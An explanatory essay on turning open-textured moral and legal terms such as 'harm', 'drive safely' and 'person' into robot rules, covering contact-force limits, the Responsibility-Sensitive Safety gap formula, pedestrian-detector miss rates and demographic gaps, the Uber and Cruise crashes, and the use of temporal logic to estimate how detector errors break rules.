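In other cases, people agree about the words and the facts and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a resident with diabetes asks the robot for a second dessert. Her nurse and her daughter agree that it will probably make her feel ill for an hour, and that this counts as a minor harm. The nurse thinks the robot should bring the dessert because the resident asked for it, and the daughter thinks it should refuse. They disagree about how much her wishes count against her health, so a sharper definition of harm would not resolve their disagreement.

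People who turn laws into software often use "open-texture" as a broad term. In *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024), Guitton, Tamo-Larrieux and colleagues apply it to vagueness, ambiguity, under-specified wording and contested values, because each can stop a programmer from encoding a clause. They say a computer can apply a speed limit of 100 km/h but not a duty to drive safely. They also point out that legislators sometimes choose open wording deliberately, to cover situations they cannot list or to reach a political compromise and leave the interpretation to the courts.

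They also tried to measure how common such terms are. Twenty law students, working in ten pairs, marked the open-textured words in parts of four European legal texts, among them the General Data Protection Regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.24 when the students worked alone and rose to 0.70 after each had reviewed their partner's list. The resulting word list flagged 65.9% of all clauses as containing an open-textured term.

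Some of that rise may come from students giving way to their partners. The researchers' check for careless answers was to compare the reasons students gave for marking words, and the mix of reasons stayed much the same in both rounds. The 65.9% is probably high for law in general, since the team chose these texts in the expectation that they would contain many such words, and a regulation on brake linings would presumably contain fewer. The low first score is the more useful figure for robotics. It suggests that one programmer, reading a rule alone, will overlook many of the words that another would have questioned. (In a later paper, Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, propose giving the search to language models.)

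### Open-texture risk

Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chen and Sun brought the legal term "open texture" into robotics. In their abstract, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Robo-ethics paper and Open-Texture Risk*, they write that officials in Japan, South Korea and elsewhere were preparing for people and robots to live side by side by 2030. Unlike industrial robots, which work in isolation under heavy regulation, these "Next Generation Robots" would be relatively autonomous, adapt to complex and unstructured places, and help people with daily tasks. Weng and colleagues propose a concept called "Safety Intelligence" to address the "Open-Texture Risk" of such machines, and doubt that Asimov's laws could ever be a suitable basis for it.

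The contrast between the two kinds of robot explains why the legal idea of open texture should matter to engineers. The builders of a fenced-off welding arm decide what it will encounter, so they can decide in advance how every term in its rules applies. But the builders of a care robot do not control what residents, visitors and makers of prosthetic hands will do. The more varied a robot's surroundings, the more often it will meet a case that its rule-writers never considered, even if its sensors are perfect.

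The blogger who comments on the abstract gives an example from his own book. Two men drink coffee at a lunch counter. The first leaves a dime for the waitress and goes. The second slides the dime over to his own place with a fingertip, then goes too. The waitress still gets the dime, the second man never picked it up, and he had no legal duty to leave a tip, but the blogger is certain that the second man stole something. If most people share that certainty, the example shows less about open texture than about definitions, because a definition of theft based on actions that a camera can record, such as picking an object up and carrying it off, would miss a theft that onlookers recognise immediately.

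### Arvan's trilemma

If a robot has to apply a moral term, someone or something must determine what the term means. Arvan considers three ways to do this in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* and argues that all three fail.

Programmers can give the machine one strict interpretation of a moral principle. In Arvan's example, a cautious programmer might translate Kant's principle that one must never treat humanity merely as a means into "never initiate physical force against a human being". Almost nobody accepts that reading without exceptions, since it would forbid pulling someone off an unsafe bridge. The programmer can add this and other exceptions, but people disagree about which exceptions to make, and it may not be possible to write rules for some things they care about, such as friendship and kindness.

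Programmers can instead let the machine choose among interpretations. People do this whenever they argue about ethics, but they also use the freedom to excuse themselves. Arvan imagines someone who watches an enemy drown and reasons that he only failed to help the man and did not kill him. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer forbidden to let humans come to harm concludes that it must enslave them to protect them. The machine therefore needs some freedom to interpret, but not too much, and there is no agreed way to measure the right amount.

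The remaining option is for the machine to learn meanings from human behaviour. People lie, steal and kill, so the machine will learn to do the same, and nobody can reliably predict what else it will learn. Arvan cites a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist and genocidal speech from the public in under a day.

Arvan illustrates the trilemma with GenEth, the Andersons' program that derives driving principles from scored cases. Two families, old friends, are driving side by side. The first family's car brakes sharply, and a distracted driver behind is about to hit it and cause a ten-car pile-up that may kill six people. Swerving into the second family's car would prevent the pile-up but kill three children. Arvan argues that GenEth would "almost certainly" swerve, because it applies a strict interpretation of harm and gives no weight to the friendship or the distracted driver's negligence.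 If programmers let it reinterpret "harm", it might classify distracted drivers as having given up their protection and start aiming at them.

The principle Arvan reprints does not support "almost certainly". Under it, one action is preferable to another if it scores at least one point better on staying in lane, preventing collisions or preventing imminent harm, or if it meets one of two longer conditions. Staying in lane scores better on the first of these. Swerving scores better on harm only if someone gives six possible deaths a worse number than three certain ones. In that case, each action is preferable to the other and GenEth gives no answer. The example therefore shows that a strict definition can fail to decide between two actions, and that the outcome depends on whoever assigns the numbers. It does not show a strict definition leading to a horrifying act.

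Arvan's general argument against strict definitions is better than the example, but its strength depends on the robot's job. He argues that no strict reading truly "plays it safe", because a machine that refuses to use force will sometimes let people die. This is a serious objection to strict definitions in a rescue robot, but a much less serious one for a robot that carries supper trays, which can stop when it is in doubt and call the nurse who is already responsible for the resident.

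The trilemma also leaves out the option of stopping to ask. Hart's judges apply fixed meanings in the core and use discretion in the penumbra. A robot could apply the fixed meanings and refer penumbral cases to a person, so nobody would have to decide how much interpretive freedom to give it. But the robot would have to recognise that a case is unusual, and it may fail to do so if its map labels the prosthetic hand as a hand or as equipment.

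The objection to learning applies to systems that copy what people do. Delphi and similar models learn from what people judge to be right, which removes some of the bad examples because people condemn a good deal of what they do. It doesn't address Arvan's complaint that the results are hard to predict. Arvan proposes giving machines the human ability to imagine possible pasts and futures, and motives to worry about them, so that they aim at the range of interpretations a moral community has publicly negotiated. He admits that this range keeps changing and is partly vague. He supports the psychology with experiments on people, including one in which disrupting this ability with magnetic stimulation made moral and prudential decisions worse, but these experiments are not evidence that a machine built this way would behave well.

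### Counts-as rules

Most engineers settle for a strict definition and choose it so that a sensor can apply it. The philosopher John Searle gave the general form of such definitions, "X counts as Y in context C". A printed slip of paper counts as money in a country whose institutions treat it as money, and a raised hand counts as a bid at an auction. In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave counts-as rules a formal logic in which the context is an institution $s$. With $F(a,x)$ for the greatest force that action $a$ puts on person $x$, and $L$ for a limit, a nursing home could adopt the rule

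$$F(a,x) > L \;\Rightarrow_s\; \mathrm{Harms}(a,x)$$

Within the home, a contact force above the limit counts as harm. When the force exceeds the limit, Jones and Sergot's logic lets us conclude that the institution treats the action as harmful, but not that the action is harmful. The institution's decision to treat it that way can be a bad one.

The counts-as rule only makes high force sufficient for harm. But a robot also has to do something when the force stays below the limit, so programmers normally have it treat every such contact as harmless. This makes high force necessary for harm as well, and the robot then misses harms that involve little or no force.

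Waismann exempted mathematics from open texture because a triangle's sides and angles describe it completely, so no later discovery can make it doubtful whether it is a triangle. A comparison such as "62 is greater than 50" is equally certain. Replacing a moral term with a measurable substitute therefore gives the ethical reasoner unambiguous inputs. It can still be doubtful whether the number matches the moral term, but the program does not check this.

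Technical and numerical terms can also be disputed. Baldini and De Benedetto (2024), in *The open texture of ‘algorithm’ in legal language*, analyse a case in which the first court and the appeal court adopted contrasting notions of "algorithm". Guitton and colleagues describe a woman in Texas who was ticketed while 34 weeks pregnant for driving in a lane reserved for cars with at least two passengers. She argued that her unborn child should count because the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. A roadside camera that counted heads without error would not help settle whether an unborn child counts as a passenger.

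### Contact limits as a substitute for harm

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, since absorbed into the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2:2025, contains a well-developed measurable substitute for the term "physical harm". The specification covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. For each region of the body, it sets a maximum force and a maximum pressure, based on the point at which contact begins to hurt.

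Limits on both force and pressure are necessary because the same force can be harmless or painful depending on the area it acts on. Suppose the limits for some body region are 100 newtons and 150 newtons per square centimetre (all figures here are invented). A padded arm that presses with 60 newtons over 6 square centimetres produces 10 newtons per square centimetre, which is within both limits. If the corner of a metal tray presses with the same force over 0.2 square centimetres, it produces 300 newtons per square centimetre and exceeds the pressure limit, although the force is still within its limit.

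A limit that the robot discovers only by exceeding it would protect nobody, so engineers convert it into a maximum speed. A simple way is to treat the struck part of the body as a spring with stiffness $k$. If the robot's moving mass is $m_R$ and the mass of the body part is $m_H$, the energy of the impact depends on the combined value $\mu = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H)$. Setting that energy equal to the energy stored in the spring at the permitted force gives the highest permitted speed:

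$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F_{max}^2}{2k} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{k\mu}}$$

For a robot arm of 5 kg, a torso of 20 kg, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 150 newtons, $\mu$ is 4 kg and the highest speed is about 0.47 metres per second. If a resident's ribs can take only half that force, the speed must also be halved. An engineer can make this adjustment once someone has supplied the resident's limit, but a standard limit for "chest" is the same for an 88-year-old woman with brittle bones as for a warehouse worker.

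The limits are a good substitute for "injury by impact or crushing". Engineers can test them with an instrument, two inspectors will get nearly the same reading, and a manufacturer knows what it has to achieve. In a factory cell, where being struck or trapped by the arm is a large part of the danger, a robot that stays within them avoids much of what "do not harm" was meant to prevent.

The contact limits cover much less in the nursing home. The robot that pushes a walking frame out of reach exerts no force on the frame's owner, so the limits permit it to cause her fall. They also permit it to block a door, startle her at night or deliver someone else's pills. Yet the blows that would save a choking resident may exceed the limit for the back, and the grip that stops a fall may also exceed a limit, although many causal definitions of harm would not count either action as harmful overall. The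 list of body regions does not include the prosthetic hand. If the programmers enter it as an object, no limit applies. If they enter it as a hand, the robot applies a pain limit to plastic fingers, which may break at a much lower force or withstand a much higher one.

### A safe distance as a substitute for safe driving

Self-driving cars need a substitute for "drive safely", the phrase that Guitton and colleagues use as their standard example of an open-textured norm. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of formal rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. One of them defines the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front. The idea is to assume the worst behaviour within stated bounds. The front car brakes as hard as it can, $b_{max}$. The rear car accelerates at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes with at least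 $b_{min}$. With $v_r$ and $v_f$ for the speeds of the rear and front cars, the gap is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{max}}$$

or zero if this comes out negative. Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s², a minimum braking rate of 4 and a maximum of 8. During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or nearly three seconds of driving.

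Once someone has chosen the constants, any engineer can check from a recording whether a car kept its distance. Choosing them requires a judgement about what "safely" means, which the formula does not provide, just as the care robot's detector did not provide its own threshold. If the rear car is assumed to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, its stopping distance falls from 60.5 to 30.25 metres and the required gap falls to 26.25 metres. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s², the required gap grows to 117 metres. If a manufacturer assumes weak braking, other drivers constantly cut in front of its cars, but assuming stronger braking leads to more collisions.

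The bounds are also assumptions that can fail. Suppose a load falls from a lorry and the front car runs into it and stops almost at once. The formula subtracted 25 metres for the front car's braking, and without them the rear car needs 81.5 metres to stop. If it kept exactly 56.5, it will hit the wreck, but under this rule it has done nothing wrong. Mobileye's researchers wanted to define who is to blame for a collision, and the verdict may be acceptable for that purpose, but not to a passenger who took "safe" to mean that nobody would get hurt.

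The gap rule includes only factors that change the distance to the car in front. It ignores that braking hard to restore the gap may throw a standing bus passenger to the floor or surprise the driver behind. The formula also leaves out how badly a collision would injure anyone, so the required gap is the same behind a cyclist as behind an armoured van travelling at the same speed with the same brakes. Other rules in the set cover cutting in, right of way and places with poor visibility. Engineers can keep adding such rules, and each will have its own constants and assumptions.

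### Terms defined by decided cases

Programmers can let past decisions define a term instead of replacing it. Bruce McLaren took this approach in SIROCCO, a program for engineering ethics, where professional codes contain phrases like "the safety of the public". He argued that such principles are too open-textured to define in a way that lets a program deduce answers from them, but that ethics boards give them meaning by applying them to the facts of particular cases. Given a description of a new case, SIROCCO retrieves earlier decisions and parts of the professional code that may be relevant, and the user reaches the verdict.

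In 2006, Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on short descriptions of killing and of letting someone die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable, without giving it a definition of wrongful killing. He then had it classify descriptions it had not seen. He concluded that some sorting of cases may be possible without explicit principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify cases they have already judged.

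Case-based definitions have an advantage over a contact limit. A nursing home that kept a file of incidents could enter the displaced walking frame as harm and the life-saving blows as no harm, without finding a quantity that differs between the two cases. The file would grow as new situations came up, which is how courts deal with open texture. Guitton and colleagues mention a Swiss decision that a driver who unbuckles and rebuckles his seat belt at a red light has done so "while driving". A court can apply that ruling to the next driver at a red light without defining driving again.

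The program still has to work out which decided case the new one resembles. Hart, quoted by Thornton, wrote that a person applying a rule must ask whether the present case resembles the plain one "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects, and both words are as open as the term they are meant to settle. The kitchen robot of Sarathy and colleagues had this problem with three cases on file. It could not tell by a clear margin whether approaching someone with a knife was more like attacking them with a baseball bat or surprising them with a bunch of flowers. More cases would give it closer matches, but also more pairs of close matches with opposite verdicts.

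People described the cases for McLaren's and Guarini's programs. Guarini's descriptions already stated that one person killed another, and often gave the motive. A robot would have to detect terms such as "kills" and "in self-defence" with its own sensors before it could consult the file of cases, and those terms are no easier to detect than "harm".

A file also contains no decision about the first case of its kind. Shapiro and Roberts write that when such a case arises, a community can decide it one way or the other, let the word develop two senses, or coin new terms, as English speakers did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother". For the cracked prosthetic hand, the home's management could rule that damage to a limb with sensation is an injury, and the programmers could then add the ruling and a detector for such limbs. Until the management decides, the robot has to act on whatever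 its programmers happened to enter for "hand".

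## Person detection and its errors

"Person" is the easiest moral term to ground, because people nearly always agree about who is one. Everyone in a nursing home would agree that a woman sitting in an armchair is a person and the armchair is not. Engineers can therefore list the correct answers, which they can't do for "harm", and count how often a detector gets them wrong.

A person detector looks for visible human bodies, which are not quite the same thing as persons. In law a company is also a person, but it has no body for a camera to find. Philosophers since John Locke have often defined a person by mental capacities such as reason and self-awareness, which do not show in a picture. The detector will also give a resident who died in her sleep an hour ago much the same score as it gave her the evening before. These differences rarely matter under the care robot's rule against harming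 a person, because nearly everyone the robot could injure has a living human body and nearly every human body in the building is alive. "Human body present" is a measurable substitute for "person", and a much closer one than contact force is for "harm".

### From an image to a label

In a camera-based detector, the early layers of the neural network respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to larger patterns, such as a head above a pair of shoulders. From these patterns the network proposes many boxes, each with a score for every label the network has learned. The software discards the boxes that score below the confidence threshold. One person usually produces several overlapping boxes, so a final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other that overlaps it heavily. This step can delete a real person's box when one resident stands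 behind another, because their two boxes may overlap as much as two boxes around a single resident would.

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives a cloud of points at known positions. A typical lidar detector divides the space into cells, computes patterns from the points in each cell, and predicts three-dimensional boxes with labels. Lidar works in the dark and measures distance directly, but its points become sparser with distance. If it fires a pulse every 0.2 degrees, a person half a metre wide returns about 14 columns of points at 10 metres and about 3 at 50 metres.

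The network learns the label "person" from training pictures in which people have drawn boxes, and nobody writes down a definition at any stage. The label's meaning therefore depends on what those people chose to put a box around.

### What counts as a detection

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the boxes that human annotators drew. The usual measure of agreement between two boxes $A$ and $B$ is the area they share divided by the area they cover together, called intersection over union:

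$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a woman stands behind a parked car that hides her legs. The annotator draws a box around her whole body, 60 pixels wide and 180 tall, or 10,800 pixels. The detector boxes only the visible part, 60 by 80, or 4,800 pixels. The overlap is 4,800/10,800, about 0.44. At the common threshold of 0.5, the test records a miss for the woman and a false positive for the detector's box, even though the detector located her. If the detector's box had been 90 pixels tall, the overlap would have been exactly 0.5. She would then have counted as detected under the rule in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari et al., 2025), but as missed under the rule in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke et al., 2022), which requires more than 0.5.

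Some tests instead use the distance between the centres of the two boxes, as *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) does for camera and lidar detectors. A common limit is 2 metres, which is tight for a lorry but loose for a pedestrian, since a box centred on the pavement could count as a correct detection of someone who has stepped into the road. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) describes the opposite problem, in which a detector that finds only the rear end of a lorry may fail both kinds of threshold, even though the rear end is the only part relevant to the car behind.

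Testers also decide which people to include in the test. Hoss gives the example of leaving out everyone more than 20 metres from a road surface, and warns that such a person may be running towards the junction. The standard benchmark for pedestrian detectors uses a "reasonable subset" of the CityPersons dataset, limited to people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues list miss rates for the F2DNet detector, averaged over several false-alarm levels, of 8.7% on the reasonable subset and 32.6% for people less than 65% visible. They also show that the subset can leave out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

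All these choices define the predicate "person" before any ethical reasoner receives it. The 8.7% applies to human figures that an annotator boxed, that are tall enough in the image and mostly in view, and that the detector's box covers closely enough. A manufacturer who cites it as evidence that a car will detect people omits those conditions.

### Mannequins, posters and costumes

Suppose the nursing home owns a mannequin on which staff practise lifting, and somebody leaves it in a chair overnight. Because it has the outline of a seated human, it will probably get a high person score. Everyone agrees that it is not a person, so the detection is a false positive, and the robot takes a detour around it. A face on a poster may cause the same error, but a lidar can correct it because a poster is flat. A test may not reveal either error. Hoss notes that labelling policies include criteria for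 leaving objects out, and if the policy leaves out mannequins and posters, the test does not count these detections as errors.

A costume can cause the more dangerous error, as when a resident's grandson visits in a bear suit and lies down on the carpet. The detector gives him 0.7 for "teddy bear" and 0.2 for "person", so the robot treats him as a toy that it may push aside. Again the concept is clear, since anyone who knows he is in the suit will call him a person.

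A video call is harder than any of these cases. The resident's daughter appears on a tablet by the bed, and on camera she is a flat face, much like the one on the poster. The robot can ignore her under the rule against harming a person, because nothing it does to the tablet will physically injure her. But suppose the home adds a rule against discussing a resident's medicines when another person is present. The daughter counts as present under that rule because she can hear everything. A detector that gives the same answer for both rules will be wrong under one of them, however accurate it becomes, so the builders need separate predicates for a body within reach and for somebody who can hear.

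### How often current detectors miss people

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians, all taller than 60 pixels, in pictures taken from cars in 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of the pedestrians on average. The best, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.6%, and the worst missed 41.9%. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector from 2025, missed 18.9%. A miss rate is hard to interpret without its threshold, because raising the threshold can increase it sharply. YOLOv12-X missed 27.5% at a threshold of 0.5 and 51.3% at 0.75.

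These rates are for single images. A moving car takes many images of the same pedestrian, and tracking software can remember her from one to the next, so a miss rate of 19% does not mean that the car overlooks every fifth person it passes. Nor are the misses independent, because someone half hidden by a van is usually still half hidden a tenth of a second later. (How likely a miss is to break a rule also depends on what the car does next.)

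Occlusion had the largest effect in the study. When an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, the miss rate rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for a wrist, elbow or shoulder and 4.7 for an eye, ear or the nose. Some of this may come from the scoring, since a box around the visible half of a body can fail the overlap test. Pose had a smaller effect. The miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people in a walking stance, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues point out that people standing still are often waiting to cross. It was also 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, who may already be crossing, than for people seen from behind.

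Distance also makes detection harder. Feifel and colleagues separated near pedestrians from distant ones at 22 metres, which they calculated as the distance an automatically braking car needs to stop from 30 km/h on a slippery road. They trained 44 detectors of four designs. Depending on the design, the detectors missed 3.8% to 5.2% of clearly visible people who were near and 9.0% to 12.4% of those who were distant, again averaged over several false-alarm levels. A car can tolerate many of the distant misses, so Ceccarelli and Montecchi propose weighting each error by its danger.

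When Feifel and colleagues lowered the detection threshold far enough, the detectors missed almost no near pedestrians. At its best setting, each detector missed at most one of the 348. But the lower thresholds also produced many of what they call ghost detections, boxes with no connection to any pedestrian. Even the design with the fewest averaged 0.48 per image, or about one for every two images, which is too many for a car to brake for each one and still drive normally.

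### Who the detectors miss more often

An average miss rate can hide a much higher one for some groups. In the best-known comparison, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Annotators had judged pedestrians' age group and gender by eye, and one dataset also had labels for skin tone.

The first version of the study reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones, and its title reflected this. The revised version, which Li and colleagues renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*, no longer supports that claim. It gives average miss rates of 30.15% for light-skinned people and 29.71% for dark-skinned people, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Three of the eight detectors show a statistically significant gap, but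 they miss light-skinned people more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Citations of the old title as evidence of a skin-tone gap therefore rely on a result that the researchers have replaced.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports similar results for a newer detector, YOLO11, whose recall stayed between about 0.82 and 0.83 across demographic groups and was slightly better for darker skin. Those pictures came from general photograph collections, where people are often larger and better lit than on a street at night. An older study, which Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite, found precision 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in darkness, but Li and colleagues found no significant average gap at night. The current evidence is against a large general gap, but it is limited for dark streets, since Li and colleagues' skin-tone comparison rests on 789 dark-skinned pedestrians from a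 single dataset.

The evidence about children is much stronger. In the revised study, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and all eight missed children significantly more often. The gap remained in better detectors such as Cascade R-CNN, which missed 5.1% of adults but 26.6% of children, about five times the rate. Li and colleagues suggest that size explains the gap, because children fill smaller boxes and missed people tend to have small boxes. If that is right, a sharper camera might help more than more training images of children. The sample had only 591 children, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though the gap appeared in all four datasets. Khoshkdahan and colleagues sorted people by pose, not age, so their results do not show whether newer detectors have narrowed the gap.

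The average miss rate for adults rose from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night, and for children from 41.3% to 63.2%. The detectors missed men and women at almost equal rates by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. Finished products also have trouble in the dark. Streetsblog San Francisco's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reported on a study that advised against relying on a vehicle's automation alone to detect pedestrians.

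*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the main driving datasets do not separate pedestrians with mobility aids from those without, so researchers cannot use their labels to calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users. *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* (Ibrahimi, Masso and Kesselring, 2026) finds that people with reduced mobility are also under-represented in empirical research on self-driving cars.

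Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park and trained seven detectors on the footage. They scored each category by average precision, which combines precision and recall over many thresholds. YOLOX, which had the best overall score, reached 72.2% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44.1% for pedestrians without an aid and 8.8% for cane users. Wheelchairs were therefore easy to recognise once a detector had been trained on them. But the volunteers were graduate students posing as users, and the result does not show how a detector trained on ordinary street pictures performs on real wheelchair users.

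The low score for canes also needs careful interpretation, because a cane is thin and the detectors often labelled its user as an ordinary pedestrian. The robot still records a person, so the mistake does not affect whether the rule "do not harm a person" covers her. But it can affect the robot's prediction of what would harm her, since the robot may not account for her risk of falling without the cane. The labels can also affect how many people a robot records. Liu and colleagues drew one box around a wheelchair user and the person pushing, plus a separate box around each of them. A robot that used only the group box would record one object instead of two people.

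### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away, travelling at about 70 km/h, and had ample room to stop. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". It used the label to predict her path, treating an "other" object as stationary and often predicting that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. Each time the label changed, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. As a result, it did not combine several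 seconds of measurements of her moving steadily across the road into a path that led in front of the car.

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did not brake for one second, a delay Uber had built in to keep the car from reacting to false alarms. The board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

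The changing labels were detection errors, and a better classifier might have prevented them. But the board also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Consistently labeling her a pedestrian would not have fixed that gap in the car's model of the world. The car could also have avoided her without classifying her as a person, if it had kept a record of her earlier positions and braked for anything moving into its path.

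### The San Francisco crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to the company Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and in January 2024 published the firm's report with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

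Exponent found that the software detected a collision but misclassified it as an impact on the side of the car. The car was programmed to move out of the way of traffic after a side impact, but would have stayed where it was if the software had classified the collision correctly. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs as the car came to a stop, but it neither classified nor tracked her after the car hit her. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

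Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible safety rule, and the car followed it. A pedestrian detector that scored higher on the usual benchmark might have done no better. Tests on the "reasonable" subset don't penalise a detector for missing people who are less than 65% visible, and someone under a car with only her lower legs showing is far less visible than that.

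## How a classification error breaks a rule unnoticed

The Cruise car recorded the collision as a side impact, and pulling over was the right response to a side impact. A car or robot can break a rule without its software detecting the violation, because the software checks the rule against its own labels.

### Kept in the record, broken in the world

Let $s_t$ be the true state of a robot's surroundings at time $t$, and $T(s_t)$ the set of predicates that are true in that state. From the sensor readings at the same moment, the labelling function produces $\ell_t$, the set of predicates that the robot records as true. A night's work leaves two sequences, the true trace $\tau = T(s_0), T(s_1), \dots$ and the recorded trace $\ell = \ell_0, \ell_1, \dots$ With $\models$ for "satisfies", the robot commits a silent violation of a rule $\varphi$ when

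$$\ell \models \varphi \quad\text{and}\quad \tau \not\models \varphi$$

The care robot commits one when it sets the laundry basket down on the resident asleep under a blanket. Its recorded trace contains a sofa and some bedding but no person, so the rule against harming a person holds over the record. The true trace contains a person and an injury. (The definition presupposes that the facts settle which predicates are true. For the cracked prosthetic hand, there is no agreed true trace to compare with the record.)

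Engineers often add a monitor, a program that checks the rule while the robot works and raises an alarm if the robot breaks it. A monitor that reads only the recorded labels cannot detect a silent violation. Suppose the sofa holds only bedding on Monday, a resident lies under the same bedding on Tuesday, and the detector outputs the same labels both times. The monitor receives the same input on both days, so it must give the same output. It can catch Tuesday's violation only by also raising an alarm on Monday, and better logic won't change this. The monitor needs information that the labels leave out, such as the scores that the threshold discarded, the detector's internal activity, another sensor or a person's answer.

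False positives are easier to notice, because staff can see a robot waiting for a dressing gown it has mistaken for a person. If the robot fails to detect a person and bruises them, a nurse may find the bruise the next morning and attribute it to a fall. If managers count violations from the robot's log, they will find none for a robot whose detector never reports a person.

### Temporal logic and the confusion matrix

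Many rules concern what happens over time. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for such rules. It starts from statements that are true or false at a single moment and combines them with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time: $\Box$ (always), $\Diamond$ (eventually), $\bigcirc$ (at the next step) and $\mathcal{U}$ (until). The traffic law on school buses, for example, comes to roughly

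$$\Box\,\big(\text{red lights} \rightarrow (\text{stopped}\;\,\mathcal{U}\;\neg\,\text{red lights})\big)$$

Whenever a school bus flashes its red lights, the car must stay stopped until they go off.

To work out how often a detector's errors will break such a rule, engineers need to know which mistakes it makes as well as how many. A confusion matrix gives this information. Its entry $C(i,j)$ is the share of things of true class $j$ that the detector labels $i$, so each column adds up to 1. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, used this one in a simulation of a car that passes a stretch of pavement:

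| Label given | Pedestrian there | Other object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The first column shows that the detector recognises a pedestrian in 10 cases out of 15, mistakes her for an object in 2, and reports an empty pavement in 3.

### From a matrix to the chance of keeping a rule

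The simulated road has 65 cells, and the pavement lies beside cell 57. If a pedestrian is there, the car must stop in cell 56. If not, it must not stop in cell 56, and it must never stop in an earlier cell. In LTL, the rule about pedestrians is equivalent to

$$\Box\,\big((\text{pedestrian} \land \text{position} \geq 56) \rightarrow (\text{position} = 56 \land \text{speed} = 0)\big)$$

The car's speed is a whole number of cells per step and can change by at most 1 at each step. At every step the detector outputs one label, and the controller treats it as true. If the label is "empty", the car speeds up towards its maximum speed. If it is "object", the car slows to a speed of 1. If it is "pedestrian", the car follows a plan that a separate program built to satisfy all three rules. The controller is therefore provably correct as long as the labels are correct.

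Badithela and colleagues turn this set-up into a Markov chain, a list of states with the probability of moving from each state to the next. They fix the truth, say that a pedestrian is present. For each combination of position and speed, they go through the three possible labels, work out where the controller would take the car after each, and give that move the probability in the matrix. From cell 55 at speed 1, for example, the car moves into cell 56 and its new speed depends on the label:

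- "pedestrian" stops it (probability 10/15)
- "object" keeps it at speed 1 (2/15)
- "empty" raises it to speed 2, if its maximum allows (3/15).

The probability of a journey is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Adding the probabilities of the journeys that satisfy the rule gives the chance that the car keeps it, and a standard model checker computes this sum.

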